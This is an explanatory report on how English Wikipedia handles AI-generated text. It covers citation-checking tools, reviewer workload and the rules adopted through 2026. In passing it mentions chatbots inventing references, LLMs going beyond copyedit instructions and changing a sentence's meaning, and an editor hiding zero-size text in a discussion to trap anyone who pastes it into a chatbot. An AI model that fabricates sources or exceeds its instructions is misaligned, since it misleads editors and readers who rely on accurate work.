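Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, described a system called SIDE that carries out all five steps. Most of them worked at Meta. SIDE searches a collection of 134 million web pages from August 2019 in two ways, by keyword and by similarity of meaning. A small language model then scores how well each passage supports the claim, and a page gets the score of its best passage:

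page score = highest score of any passage on the page

If a page from the search scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE suggests it as a replacement. Using millions of existing citations, the researchers trained the scoring model to rank the source chosen by editors higher than the pages from the search. Some of those citations were bad, but the method works as long as most are good.

Petroni and colleagues tested whether SIDE could spot bad citations by mixing citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" with citations from Featured Articles. At a strict setting, about 90% of the citations SIDE flagged were ones editors had tagged, but it found only 15% of the tagged citations. A crude rule based on the specificity of the web address also did surprisingly well, because many of the bad citations linked to pages such as a newspaper's front page. That rule would probably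 be less useful against chatbot text, which often cites specific, relevant-looking articles.

The researchers then showed Wikipedia users claims whose existing citations SIDE had scored poorly, along with SIDE's best alternative, without saying which was which. In 106 judgments by 43 users, people chose SIDE's source 26% of the time, the existing one 16% of the time and neither about 39% of the time. The study appeared in a journal in October 2023 with slightly different figures, which Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* gives as 21% for SIDE, 10% for the existing citation and 39% with no preference. Aleksandra Urman, a researcher at the University of Zurich, took the 39% to mean that people wanted neither source, which fits the earlier version. In those cases, she noted, an editor would still have to look for a source.

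So SIDE was better at finding weak citations than at replacing them. For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, crowdworkers did prefer its suggestions to the existing ones 70% of the time, but they saw only one passage from each source, chosen by SIDE. When the researchers rechecked 136 existing citations in which crowdworkers had found no evidence, about 30% of the sources fully supported the claim.

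### The checkers that volunteers built

Volunteers have since written their own tools around commercial and open-source LLMs. *Source Verification AI Assistant* (Phlsph7, 2023) describes an early, experimental one that searches a source for sentences supporting a claim and quotes them. With a newer tool, described in *AI Source Verification*, an editor clicks a footnote and gets a verdict and an explanation. Alaexis, who wrote the tool, estimates that it catches about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis also found a real accuracy problem in roughly one in 20 to 50 of the references checked.

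Those numbers imply that most of the tool's warnings are false, as Alaexis tells users. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 citations if the tool caught 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones.

| | 2% are bad | 5% are bad | 25% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations flagged | 14 of 20 | 35 of 50 | 175 of 250 |
| Good citations flagged | 147 | About 143 | About 113 |
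| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 20% | 61% |
| Citations a person reads per bad one found, with the tool | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| The same, picking citations at random | 50 | 20 | 4 |

When 2% of citations are bad, more than nine in ten flags are false. Even so, an editor who reads every flagged source finds bad citations about four times as fast as one who picks footnotes at random.

The 25% column roughly matches the Foundation's sample of beginners' edits. Of the first 51 claims the staff member judged, all by people with fewer than ten edits, the source fully supported about 30%, partly supported 25% and didn't support 25%. The rest had sources in other languages or sources that wouldn't load. A checker would therefore be much more useful on newcomers' edits than on the encyclopedia as a whole. These figures also suggest that new editors' citations are often poor, although nobody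 sorted the claims by whether AI had written them.

One in 20 is far below the 27% that Walden and colleagues measured in biographies, but they scored more strictly than Alaexis, who counted problems that a person would consider genuine.

Alaexis's percentages are rough, since the data set Alaexis mentions in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* has only about 100 checks. Claude did best in the tests, and open-source models did nearly as well. The existing tools couldn't handle a sentence whose references each support a different part of it. 林 reports Lebleu as saying that the volunteers' source checker still made mistakes as of October 2026.

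Few people used these tools at first. Alaexis's had 14 active users in early 2026. The Foundation could reach far more people, since 78,460 edits in December 2025 added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor alone. If a checker could evaluate 40,000 citations a month, and 5% of those were bad, it would produce about 7,100 warnings, and someone would have to read them all to find the 1,400 that were right.

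### Looking for contradictions between articles

Checking Wikipedia against itself avoids the problem of paywalls. CLAIRE, the program behind the earlier estimate that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact, works this way. It is described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025). CLAIRE takes one short statement, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages, and uses what it finds to determine whether to search again. It can also look up the difference between people with similar names, or use an LLM to explain a technical term. Finally, it scores from 0 to 1 how likely the statement is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

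For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article said he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. An editor reading only one of the articles would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen statements. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. The other 21 were false alarms or unconfirmed. CLAIRE often mixes up people who share a name, and it can treat rounding as a disagreement. The rates the paper quotes by subject range from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. All of them are well above the overall 3.3%, so they can't be shares of confirmed contradictions in the same sample.

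On a harder test set, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of statements correctly. A simpler program that searched once and made a single judgment got 69.0%, and calling every statement consistent would have scored 59%. These results are for GPT-4o, now an old model.

Eight experienced editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes using it to look for contradictions in one article, and 30 minutes checking a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE, they found 64.7% more contradictions per hour, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. In a typical article, an editor would spend more of the half hour on false alarms.

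A contradiction also doesn't show which article is wrong, so an editor still has to consult the sources. The researchers' recruited labelers took 6.5 minutes per statement with CLAIRE's findings in front of them. At that pace, reviewing the 44 flags would take nearly five hours, or about 12 minutes per confirmed contradiction. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia contains between 38 and 122 million inconsistent facts. Confirming 80 million of them would take about 16 million hours, not including the time to correct them.

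### Asking a chatbot to find a mistake

For a month from 5 October 2025, Tilman Bayer, who writes for The Signpost, asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in each day's featured article. Bayer (2025) reports in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* that it found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31. ChatGPT reported 56 errors altogether, and he agreed with 38 of them (68%). He had corrected 35 by the time he wrote.

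That is a much better hit rate than the citation checker's. ChatGPT could pick the most suspicious statement in a long article, while the citation checker has to judge whichever footnote an editor clicks. Bayer was the only judge, and the experiment can't show how many errors ChatGPT missed. Even so, the errors had survived Wikipedia's most demanding review, and one volunteer fixed most of them in about a month.

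An error that AI flags stays in Wikipedia until someone corrects it. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) notes that CLAIRE's extension apparently hadn't been released, and that an error the researchers used as an example was still in Wikipedia. It also summarizes research on 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Of these, 71.6% were problematic and stayed in articles for a median of more than three and a half years. A Wikipedia bot already marks retracted papers in reference lists, but rewriting the sentences that relied on them takes a person who understands the subject.

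### Prompts before an edit goes live

A checker can also warn the writer, who probably still has the source open. The Wikimedia Foundation's Edit Check does this in the visual editor before people publish, and many of its checks appear only for less experienced editors. One prompts for a reference when someone adds text without one, and another warns about wording that doesn't sound neutral. Since September 2026, people on English Wikipedia have also seen a warning when they paste text that the software identifies as coming from a chatbot.

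The reference prompt deals with missing citations, which are only part of the problem. All 51 claims by beginners in the Foundation's sample came with a new reference, yet fewer than a third were fully supported. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's paragraph could satisfy the prompt by asking the chatbot for a citation. In a trial that counted only added references, that edit would count as a success. A more useful trial would show the prompt to a random half of newcomers and then have people check the claims against the sources.

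A tone prompt has a similar weakness, because promoters can also learn from it which words to avoid. But its false alarms do less harm than those of a tool that reverts edits, because the writer can keep the wording.

In early 2026, Foundation staff were still deciding whether to show citation verdicts to newcomers or only to patrollers. Sam Walton of the Foundation said that checking references was one of the more time-consuming parts of review, especially for drafts. Alaexis warned that a filter that acted on the verdicts could discourage new editors, and instead suggested a bot that tags doubtful citations or posts them on the talk page. Starting with patrollers seems sensible because so many flags are false.

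### What students in seven classes reported

Wiki Education asked students in seven of its autumn 2025 classes to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students said the tool had helped. They used AI to choose topics, notice missing sections, find sources and the databases that held them, check drafts against the assignment's requirements, and correct spelling. One student asked for a more casual version of their text but discarded it because it didn't sound like them.

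The 87% is a share of responses, not students, and some students responded several times. Students who tried a chatbot once and gave up may not have filled in the form. Students also judged for themselves what was "helpful", and someone new to a subject may be pleased with a list of sources that an expert would find poor. Wiki Education, which calls the survey informal, reported no expert check of the students' judgments.

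Nobody in the survey reported using AI to draft text, which their training had told them not to do. Across all of Wiki Education's programs that term, Pangram flagged text as AI-generated in live articles by 5% of participants. Students in the seven classes may have drafted with AI less often than other participants, or they may have been reluctant to admit it. The survey is decent evidence that students like using AI for research and checking, but not that their articles improved.

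### What if people stop checking?

The main objection to all these tools is that people may treat anything unflagged as correct. None of the tests above measured this, and CLAIRE's test couldn't have, because the editors had to work without outside searches while using the extension.

Some arithmetic shows when this would matter. Suppose an editor reads every flagged source and always judges it correctly. Then

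share of bad citations caught = share flagged + share not flagged × chance that the editor checks those anyway

If the editor stops checking unflagged citations, the last term is zero and the editor catches only the bad citations that the tool flags. The tool then helps only if it catches more bad citations than the editor would have caught without it. A tool that detects 70% of bad citations would improve the results of a patroller who used to catch 20% and worsen those of a reviewer who used to catch 90%.

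The standard is harder to meet when the tool can't read the source. If it can evaluate only half the citations and the editor assumes that any it doesn't flag are fine, the tool catches about 35% of the bad citations. That would still improve most articles, since few have their sources checked carefully, but it could make the review of a prospective Featured Article worse. A checker should therefore list the citations it couldn't read separately from those that passed.

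False alarms matter less if people read the flagged sources before removing anything. Checking flagged citations is more productive than checking at random whenever the tool flags a larger share of bad citations than of good ones, so even a 15% false positive rate is tolerable. But if editors removed flagged claims without looking, and 5% of citations were bad, the false positive rate would have to be below 3.7% for more than half of the removals to be justified. For nine in ten to be justified, the rate would have to be about 0.4%, close to the rates that ClueBot NG's developers argued over.

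One volunteer has proposed a bot that would compare whole articles with their sources and mark articles as automatically reviewed if it finds no problems. If the bot used a tool that misses 30% of bad citations, the mark could lead people to skip articles that still contain errors. Phlsph7's approach of quoting the supporting sentence from the source seems safer, because an editor can compare the quote with the claim in a few seconds instead of relying on the tool's assessment.

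## What does AI text do to volunteers' workload and trust?

Volunteers who review new articles say that AI text is overwhelming them. A chatbot can produce footnotes much faster than people can check them, and although a citation checker can flag a doubtful footnote, somebody still has to read the source. The broadest study of English Wikipedia's edit history found little lasting change after ChatGPT's release, but it counted edits rather than the time volunteers spent on them. Editors have also lost some of the signs they used to judge newcomers, and a few people who wrote their own text have had to deny using a chatbot.

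### Minutes to generate, hours to check

Suppose a chatbot writes an article with 20 cited sentences in two minutes. If a reviewer takes five minutes to check each sentence against its source, checking the whole article takes 100 minutes, 50 times as long as writing it. A person writing the same article from books might spend a day on it, which is longer than the review would take.

A reviewer doesn't always need the whole 100 minutes. In most of the articles Wiki Education's audit flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, so opening two or three sources would usually be enough to reject one. The review takes the full time when the topic deserves an article and somebody wants to save the text, because the reviewer then has to check which sentences are sound.

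According to the headline quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, generating bogus content quickly is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly. Speedy deletion helps with the worst pages, but someone still has to read a plausible article with real sources.

### How a small rise in drafts becomes a backlog

A review queue grows whenever drafts arrive faster than reviewers can deal with them:

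weekly growth = drafts arriving − (reviewer hours ÷ hours per review)

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to an imaginary group of reviewers who have 52 hours a week between them. An ordinary draft takes 30 minutes to review, and an AI-written draft that needs its sources checked takes 90.

| | At first | 10 more ordinary drafts | 10 AI-written drafts instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts arriving per week | 100 | 110 | 110 |
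| Hours needed per week | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Weekly growth of the backlog | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| Backlog after a year | 0 | 312 | 1,144 |

The group starts with two spare hours. Ten extra drafts would leave it three hours short, or 13 hours short if the drafts are AI-written. In the AI-written case, a 10% rise in drafts requires 30% more reviewing time, and by the end of the year a new draft would wait about 13 weeks for review.

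If the AI-written drafts stopped after a year, reviewers would still have a backlog of 676 hours of work. With two spare hours a week, they would need six and a half years to clear it.

Real volunteers don't work fixed hours. They can make a special effort, as new page patrollers did when they cleared most of their backlog by 2018. But they can also review less carefully. The imaginary group could avoid a backlog by giving each AI-written draft 12 minutes instead of 90, and someone who looked only at the length of the queue wouldn't notice the change.

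Any extra hours probably come out of other work on the encyclopedia. Reeves and Simperl note that experienced editors already spend much of their time on administration and quality control, which leaves little for writing new articles. Song and colleagues found that a few dozen people using a translation tool created a lasting review backlog on Korean Wikipedia.

### What reviewers and administrators report

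The evidence about the volume of AI text is mostly testimony. One reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, a 2025 press article, said reviewers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Another said the false statements and fake references took "an incredible amount of experienced editor time to clean up". In March 2026, an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said more and more administrative reports concerned LLMs and editors "were being overwhelmed".

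A task on Wikimedia Phabricator describes the same concern about patrollers and administrators. It focuses on Articles for Creation, the review process for drafts.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares the effect of AI text on Wikipedia, open-source software and academic journals to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a server by sending it more requests than it can handle. It also warns of dire consequences for volunteers' motivation. The comparison fits the queue arithmetic, but the paper makes a general argument about many communities and doesn't measure the effect on Wikipedia's.

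At least one press quotation came from a reviewer who was supporting a new deletion rule, and people who find AI text easy to handle have less reason to comment. Still, reviewers see the drafts that most researchers leave out of their studies. The accounts are good evidence that some volunteers feel overwhelmed, but they don't include weekly hours or show how many of those hours AI has added.

### How WikiProject AI Cleanup works

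In late 2023, some editors noticed that odd articles shared the same phrases. Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, says in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the editors reproduced the style with ChatGPT and so got a list of catchphrases to search for. They set up the project to collect their findings and repair the articles.

According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, project members usually start by using Wikipedia's own search engine to look for several suspicious phrases at once, preferably ones that chatbots favored in the same period. For example, "stands as a testament" is typical of 2023 and early 2024, so a member would look first at edits from those years.

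Next they find the edit that added the text. If the edit dates from before 2023, an LLM almost certainly didn't write the text. According to the guide, suspected text turns out to be that old "startlingly often". The original edit may also contain stronger evidence that later editors removed, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user. Sometimes several people have corrected a series of false statements in the same article without realizing that the statements had a common origin.

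林 reports that members then check the article's first version and the author's other recent additions, and mentions WikiBlame, a tool for finding who inserted a passage. Someone's editing pace can also be a clue. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of Lebleu's IEEE Spectrum interview, gives the example of five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes.

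Checking the sources takes longer. When a reference doesn't exist, members remove it and the content attached to it. They replace poor sources or cut the text that depends on them, and compare what's left with the remaining sources. Lebleu's check of the book cited in the La Bourdonnaye draft settled only one citation, and whoever takes on an article has to check the others the same way.

If the topic deserves an article, members rewrite the page or cut it to a stub. They can move an article less than 90 days old back to draft, and they nominate hopeless ones for deletion. They also try to talk to the person who added the text, since one careless editor may be responsible for dozens of articles. Cases that one volunteer can't handle go to a public AI noticeboard.

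Volunteers also deal with AI text outside articles, when people post chatbot-written arguments on talk pages. Other editors have to read or hide these posts, ask the people posting them to use their own words, and report those who continue.

### What the edit history shows

If AI had greatly increased the work of coordinating Wikipedia, one might expect more activity on its discussion pages. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in the history of English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025. They compared edits to articles with edits to article talk pages, user talk pages, the project pages that hold policies and requests for comment, and the discussions attached to those project pages. They excluded known bots and people who edited without an account.

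Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses articles as the baseline:

effect = change in a discussion area after ChatGPT − change in articles after ChatGPT

This method removes the effects of anything that influenced all of Wikipedia equally, such as a general loss of editors. Reeves and colleagues applied it separately to the level of activity from December 2022 onward and to the monthly rate of change.

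| Compared with articles | Edits | People editing | New users taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article talk pages | +10.8% | −8.0% | +43.5% |
| Project pages | −22% | −12.9% | −19.6% |
| Project discussions | −25% | −21.1% | No clear change |

These figures describe the level of editing, and Reeves and colleagues' reading of them as an immediate shock from ChatGPT's release is doubtful. Their formula gives each area its own average before and after December 2022 but assumes the same trend for all areas. For years, editing of project pages had been declining faster than editing of articles, so its later average would be lower even if nothing had happened that month. With 32 months on each side, a steady decline of 0.8% a month relative to articles would appear as a drop of about 23%.

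The comparison of monthly rates avoids this problem, so it supports their conclusion better. They found no lasting change in the trend for edits, editors or new users in any area. The one exception among their measures was a slight fall in the share of editing sessions that included a user talk page, but the statistical evidence for it was weak.

ChatGPT doesn't seem to have greatly changed how Wikipedia's editors divide their activity, at least up to July 2025. This doesn't contradict the reviewers.

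Edit counts don't measure how much time volunteers spend. A volunteer who deletes a false sentence after an afternoon in a library has made one edit, the same as someone who fixes a comma. Reading a source and finding that it supports the claim doesn't add to the count.

The study also left out draft pages, where reviewers say the influx of AI text is worst. Its baseline, article edits, includes cleanup, because removing AI text from an article counts as an edit. If AI had increased work on articles and talk pages by the same percentage, the method would show no effect. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that they can't comment on the impact on article editing. They also suggest that work on AI may have drawn attention away from other discussions, which would leave the total amount of discussion about the same.

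A few dozen people do most of the manual reviewing, and their workload could double without visibly changing the site-wide edit count. The data also end before the autumn of 2025, and Lebleu's estimate of AI text among new articles and drafts later reached about 20%.

The study's longer-term results are more worrying than its result about ChatGPT. Edits to project discussions have fallen 78% from their peak, compared with 55% for articles, and in most areas the busiest 1% of editors do a growing share of the work. A community that depends on fewer people is less able to handle even a modest increase in checking.

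### Easier to start, harder to do well

LLMs don't affect all editors in the same way. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 people who had used LLMs for editing, 11 by video call and five by email.

Newcomers said chatbots had encouraged them to take part. One had to pay for transport to reach a library, and now asked a chatbot about a topic before deciding whether to go. Another, whose native language wasn't English, used ChatGPT to proofread.

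A newcomer who generates an article has to decide which parts of it belong in an encyclopedia, which takes knowledge of sourcing and tone that most people acquire over years. One beginner reread a chatbot's text several times but couldn't tell what to remove until another editor pointed out the problem. An editor with 20 years' experience said that he quickly knew which suggestions to reject, but that a new user would just "accept, accept, accept".

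New editors have traditionally started with small jobs such as correcting grammar, and learned the rules from how others reacted. Zhou and colleagues argue that LLMs let newcomers skip this stage, so they face difficult editorial decisions first. They concede that some of these newcomers might have started with a whole article anyway. The beginner who learned from a correction shows that learning from feedback still works to some extent, but the reviewer now has to read a long generated draft instead of a one-word fix.

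Other editors reacted very differently to newcomers and veterans. One newcomer published a draft and immediately got a message saying that it looked LLM-written and wasn't wanted. A section's author praised one veteran's copyediting as the best they had ever seen, and the veteran told the interviewers that ChatGPT had done it. Wikipedia had already lost newcomers to automated reverts, and rejections like this newcomer's may drive away more.

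Only four or five of the study's 16 participants were beginners, and some of the claims about newcomers came from veterans. The veterans also judged the quality of their own work, though one said that fewer people now had to clean up after him. Everyone in the study had used LLMs, so it leaves out editors who refuse to use them and those who mainly encounter AI text when deleting it.

### Why good writing no longer earns trust

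Sage Ross of Wiki Education thinks the erosion of trust is the most significant change generative AI has brought to Wikipedia. Editors used to judge a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed some familiarity with the subject. Writing like that didn't prove the text was accurate, but it was a useful sign because careless people usually wrote badly.

Fluent AI text makes this shortcut less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of 100 newcomers' drafts, 40 come from careful people and 60 from careless ones. Without chatbots, all 40 careful drafts read well, but only six of the careless ones do. A reviewer who sees a well-written draft can be 87% sure that its author was careful (40 out of 46). If chatbots raise the number of well-written careless drafts from six to 54, that falls to 43% (40 out of 94). The newcomers are as careful with their facts as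 before, but good writing is now a much weaker sign of care, and about twice as many drafts need a proper check.

Reviewers can use other evidence, such as the person's editing history, but a genuine newcomer doesn't have one. The careful 40 are therefore worse off too, because their writing no longer sets them apart.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

People who suspect that a text is AI-generated are often wrong, and their confidence doesn't reliably show whether they are right. Most survey respondents in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) thought they could tell AI text from human writing, but the people interviewed for the study often couldn't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who used "AI-generated" to criticize generic or repetitive books that could not have contained any LLM text. According to the same study, suspicion is a stronger signal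 when several readers reach it independently, which is a reason to ask a second editor before accusing anyone.

Even expert readers would make many mistakes at Wikipedia's scale. In the experiment cited on the Signs of AI writing page, experts wrongly flagged 3.3% of human texts. About 450 new articles a day need manual review. If reviewers judged them all by style, with the same error rate, they would wrongly suspect about 12 human-written articles a day if 20% of the total were AI-written, or about 14 if 5% were. The cleanup guide forbids using a detector as the sole evidence for an accusation.

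One veteran in the interview study said that "being called out wrongly infuriated me". In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on the Discourse software's support forum, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years says that somebody wrongly accused them of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. They complained to the Arbitration Committee, which summarily dismissed the case, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which rejected the complaint without giving a reason.

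The same editor describes a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a California site that is culturally important to the Modoc people. The article's author had to deny using AI four times. Another editor had hidden zero-size text in the discussion to catch anyone who pasted it into a chatbot for a reply, but the author didn't trigger the trap. The editor describing the dispute also complains that others discounted the author's indigenous knowledge, though Wikipedia's verifiability policy excludes unpublished knowledge regardless of who supplies it. The same account includes reports of several people leaving German Wikipedia after unfair accusations. All this comes from someone with a grievance, so it is evidence of how an accusation can feel but not of how often accusations are wrong.

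A writer accused of using a chatbot will find it hard to prove that they didn't. Quoting the source passage that supports each claim is easier, and it also gives the reviewer what they need to judge the article.

Disclosure might reduce the suspicion. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment with research abstracts, readers who were told that an LLM had helped expressed more trust. Without disclosure, they were often suspicious even of text that people had written alone. Wikipedia's editors may be less forgiving. One person in the interview study had seen others severely criticize an article for being AI-generated, and thought that they sometimes attacked good edits for that reason. Another reworked his chatbot's text so heavily before publishing it that nobody noticed or complained.

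## What rules has English Wikipedia adopted, and how do they work?

English Wikipedia went from having no general rule on LLMs to banning most LLM-written article text in a little over three years. Editors first failed to agree on a policy, then adopted narrow rules for the clearest cases, and in March 2026 banned using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles. They have since made it easier to remove the past work of people who used AI. Most of these rules depend on showing that an LLM wrote the text, which is often the hardest part.

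### The proposals that failed

Editors started debating chatbot text on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's central discussion forum, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The Signpost reported in January 2023 that the debate had also reached Wikimedia's mailing list, and that the editor JPxG had written a page about large language models. In October 2023, editors held a request for comment on whether that page was ready to become an official rule. According to Wikipedia's project page on artificial intelligence, there was an "overwhelming consensus to not promote" it. A separate proposal failed in January 2024, when editors couldn't agree on any wording for a policy or guideline.

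Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) cites Chaotic Enby, a Wikipedia administrator, who explained that editors agreed something had to change but disagreed on how, and found the earlier proposals either too vague or too rigid. In 2023, some also thought a ban was too harsh because LLMs could save editors time.

There was also a reasonable case for not adding a rule about AI. Invented references break the verifiability policy whoever writes them, so editors could already remove the worst chatbot text. A special rule would have been hard to enforce, too. In March 2023, editors discussed a tag for LLM edits but concluded that it was impractical with the technology available then.

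Editors settled narrower questions more easily. After a request for comment that began in December 2024, administrators and people closing discussions could discount, strike out or collapse comments that were obviously LLM-generated. In 2025, editors also agreed not to use most images generated wholly by AI. But in January 2025 they rejected a broader proposal that would have accepted LLMs for translation and grammar but not on talk pages. The ban they adopted 14 months later has similar exceptions.

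### G15, the ground for speedy deletion

Until August 2025, deleting a plainly AI-generated article usually required a seven-day discussion. Reviewers wanted a faster process, and a request for comment that July produced overwhelming consensus for a new speedy deletion criterion, G15, "LLM-generated pages without human review". It covers drafts and other pages as well as articles.

The criterion applied to pages that "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" and that evidently had no reasonable human review, according to the volunteers' cleanup project in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. An administrator infers both the AI origin and the lack of review from the same signs. One is wording that a chatbot addressed to its user. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives the example "Here is your article about…", which anyone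 who had proofread the page would have deleted. Another is a clearly wrong citation, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist.

Editors kept the list of signs that justify speedy deletion short. In August 2025, they decided against adding Markdown formatting because people use it too. A proposal to add emojis didn't win consensus either. Most of the habits listed on Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing page, such as inflated praise, aren't enough for speedy deletion.

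This protects people who merely write like a chatbot, but it also means G15 misses most bad AI articles. Only 7% of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's audit had an invented source. An administrator could have deleted the others under G15 only if they contained another listed sign. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup called speedy deletion a "band-aid" in August 2025 because some AI articles would still stay up for a week while editors discussed them.

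Editors amended G15 a year later. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) report in *Again and Again* that it now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists additional technical indicators. Levivich, the editor who closed the discussion, noted that it was somewhat unclear how to treat code, such as templates and JavaScript. The new name no longer mentions human review, which fits the ban, because the ban prohibits most LLM-written articles even if a person has reviewed them.

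### The guideline of November 2025

G15 let administrators delete some AI-generated pages, but Wikipedia had no rule against creating them. To fill that gap, editors discussed a guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) in October 2025 and, according to Willison (2025), adopted it on 24 November. The original version was two sentences long. It said that LLMs can be useful but that editors should not use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch".

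The words "from scratch" left a large gap in the guideline. Someone could write two sentences about a village and have a chatbot expand them to 2,000 words, or add ten generated paragraphs to an existing article. The beetle article already existed when someone added the AI-written paragraphs. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

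### The ban of March 2026

Lebleu proposed a stricter version, and the request for comment on it closed on 20 March 2026. Under the new text, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with exceptions for copyediting and translation. The stated reason is that LLM text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. The rule is a guideline, which allows occasional exceptions, although 404 Media and other outlets called it a policy.

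Sources report the vote as either 40 to 2 or 44 to 2. The 40 to 2 count is better supported, as 404 Media reported it at the time. Quartz gave the same figure but took it from other outlets, so it isn't independent confirmation. Adair's "more than 40 editors" fits either count. More than 95% of voters supported the ban by either count.

A few dozen people decided what tens of thousands of editors may do, which isn't unusual on Wikipedia. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, told Adair that other editors had disapproved of LLM text for a while and that she liked having a simple, clear rule. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, didn't think the rule was strict enough.

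### Copyediting your own writing

Editors may ask an LLM to suggest basic copyedits to text they wrote themselves. They have to review the suggestions, and the LLM must not add content of its own. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but isn't binding, interprets "basic" narrowly. Basic copyedits include fixes to spelling, punctuation, capitalization and simple formatting, and small style changes such as cutting a redundant phrase or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting.

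The guideline warns that LLMs can go beyond their instructions and change the meaning of a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. Suppose an editor writes, "The bridge was opened in 1926 and it was closed after the flood." An LLM might tidy this to "The bridge opened in 1926 and closed after the flood", which is a basic copyedit. It might also suggest "The bridge opened in 1926, but the flood forced it to close." That version reads better, but it adds the claim that the flood caused the closure, and the source may give only the order of events.

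This exception is hard to police because other people see only the finished text. In the neutrality experiment, GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per sentence, far more than a basic copyedit would. An editor who asks a chatbot to "fix the grammar" and accepts every change could break the guideline without realizing it.

Editors may also use LLMs to look for problems in an article, such as information repeated in two sections or an infobox that contradicts the prose. They can ask for an outline or a critique, but they have to check the advice and write the text themselves. Under the information page's guidance, editors also should not paste LLM output into drafts. If they use an LLM to modify text, they should mention it in the edit summary.

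### Translating with an LLM

The other exception lets editors use an LLM to translate an article from another language edition into English. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* lists the main conditions. Translators must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct. They must also remove any fabricated content from the LLM's output and check the original article's sources.

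A faithful translation isn't enough to meet the last condition, because it can still carry over unsupported claims. Checking every source in a long article may take more time than the LLM saves, so translators will be tempted to skip it.

Because of these exceptions, the guideline doesn't ban all LLM-written text. A patroller who recognizes AI text in a translated article still has to check whether the translator met the conditions.

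### Who has to prove what

The ban also changed how editors argue about citations. Normally, anyone who removes sourced material must name a specific problem with it. This requirement gave careless chatbot users an advantage.

The information page reverses this for text that an LLM is known to have written. Editors may presume the text is unsuitable without finding a particular false or unsupported sentence. Whoever added it, or wants to restore it, has to show that it complies with the rules.

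The presumption applies only when editors are certain, or reasonably close to certain, that the text came from an LLM. According to a footnote on the information page, they often aren't. But in many cases they are, such as when someone who has created a long series of articles admits, when asked, that the articles are AI-generated.

Editors need separate grounds to penalize the person who added the text. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that some people naturally write like LLMs, so style alone can't justify sanctions. Editors should instead consider whether the text follows the core content policies and look at the person's recent edits. A patroller can therefore remove an unsupported paragraph immediately without deciding how its author wrote it.

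### Removing a person's past work

Sometimes editors discover that one person has been adding AI text for months. Checking 60 articles with 20 cited sentences each would take 100 hours at five minutes per sentence. By mid-2026, after a request for comment, editors had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets them remove a series of contributions without examining each one. Wikipedia already had a form of presumptive deletion for copyright violations, and the rule for OKA's paid translators works on a similar principle.

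The guideline covers editors in any of four situations:

- They are blocked for AI use, even if the block covers only part of the site.
- They are inactive, meaning they have made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days.
- They have disclosed their AI use and agreed to the cleanup.
- Editors have reached a consensus on a public noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.

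The editor must be in one of these groups, and the contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that others have determined were very likely AI-generated. Without the second requirement, anyone who took a month off could lose all their work. A blocked editor must also have had enough time to appeal, usually around a week, and no appeal can be under way.

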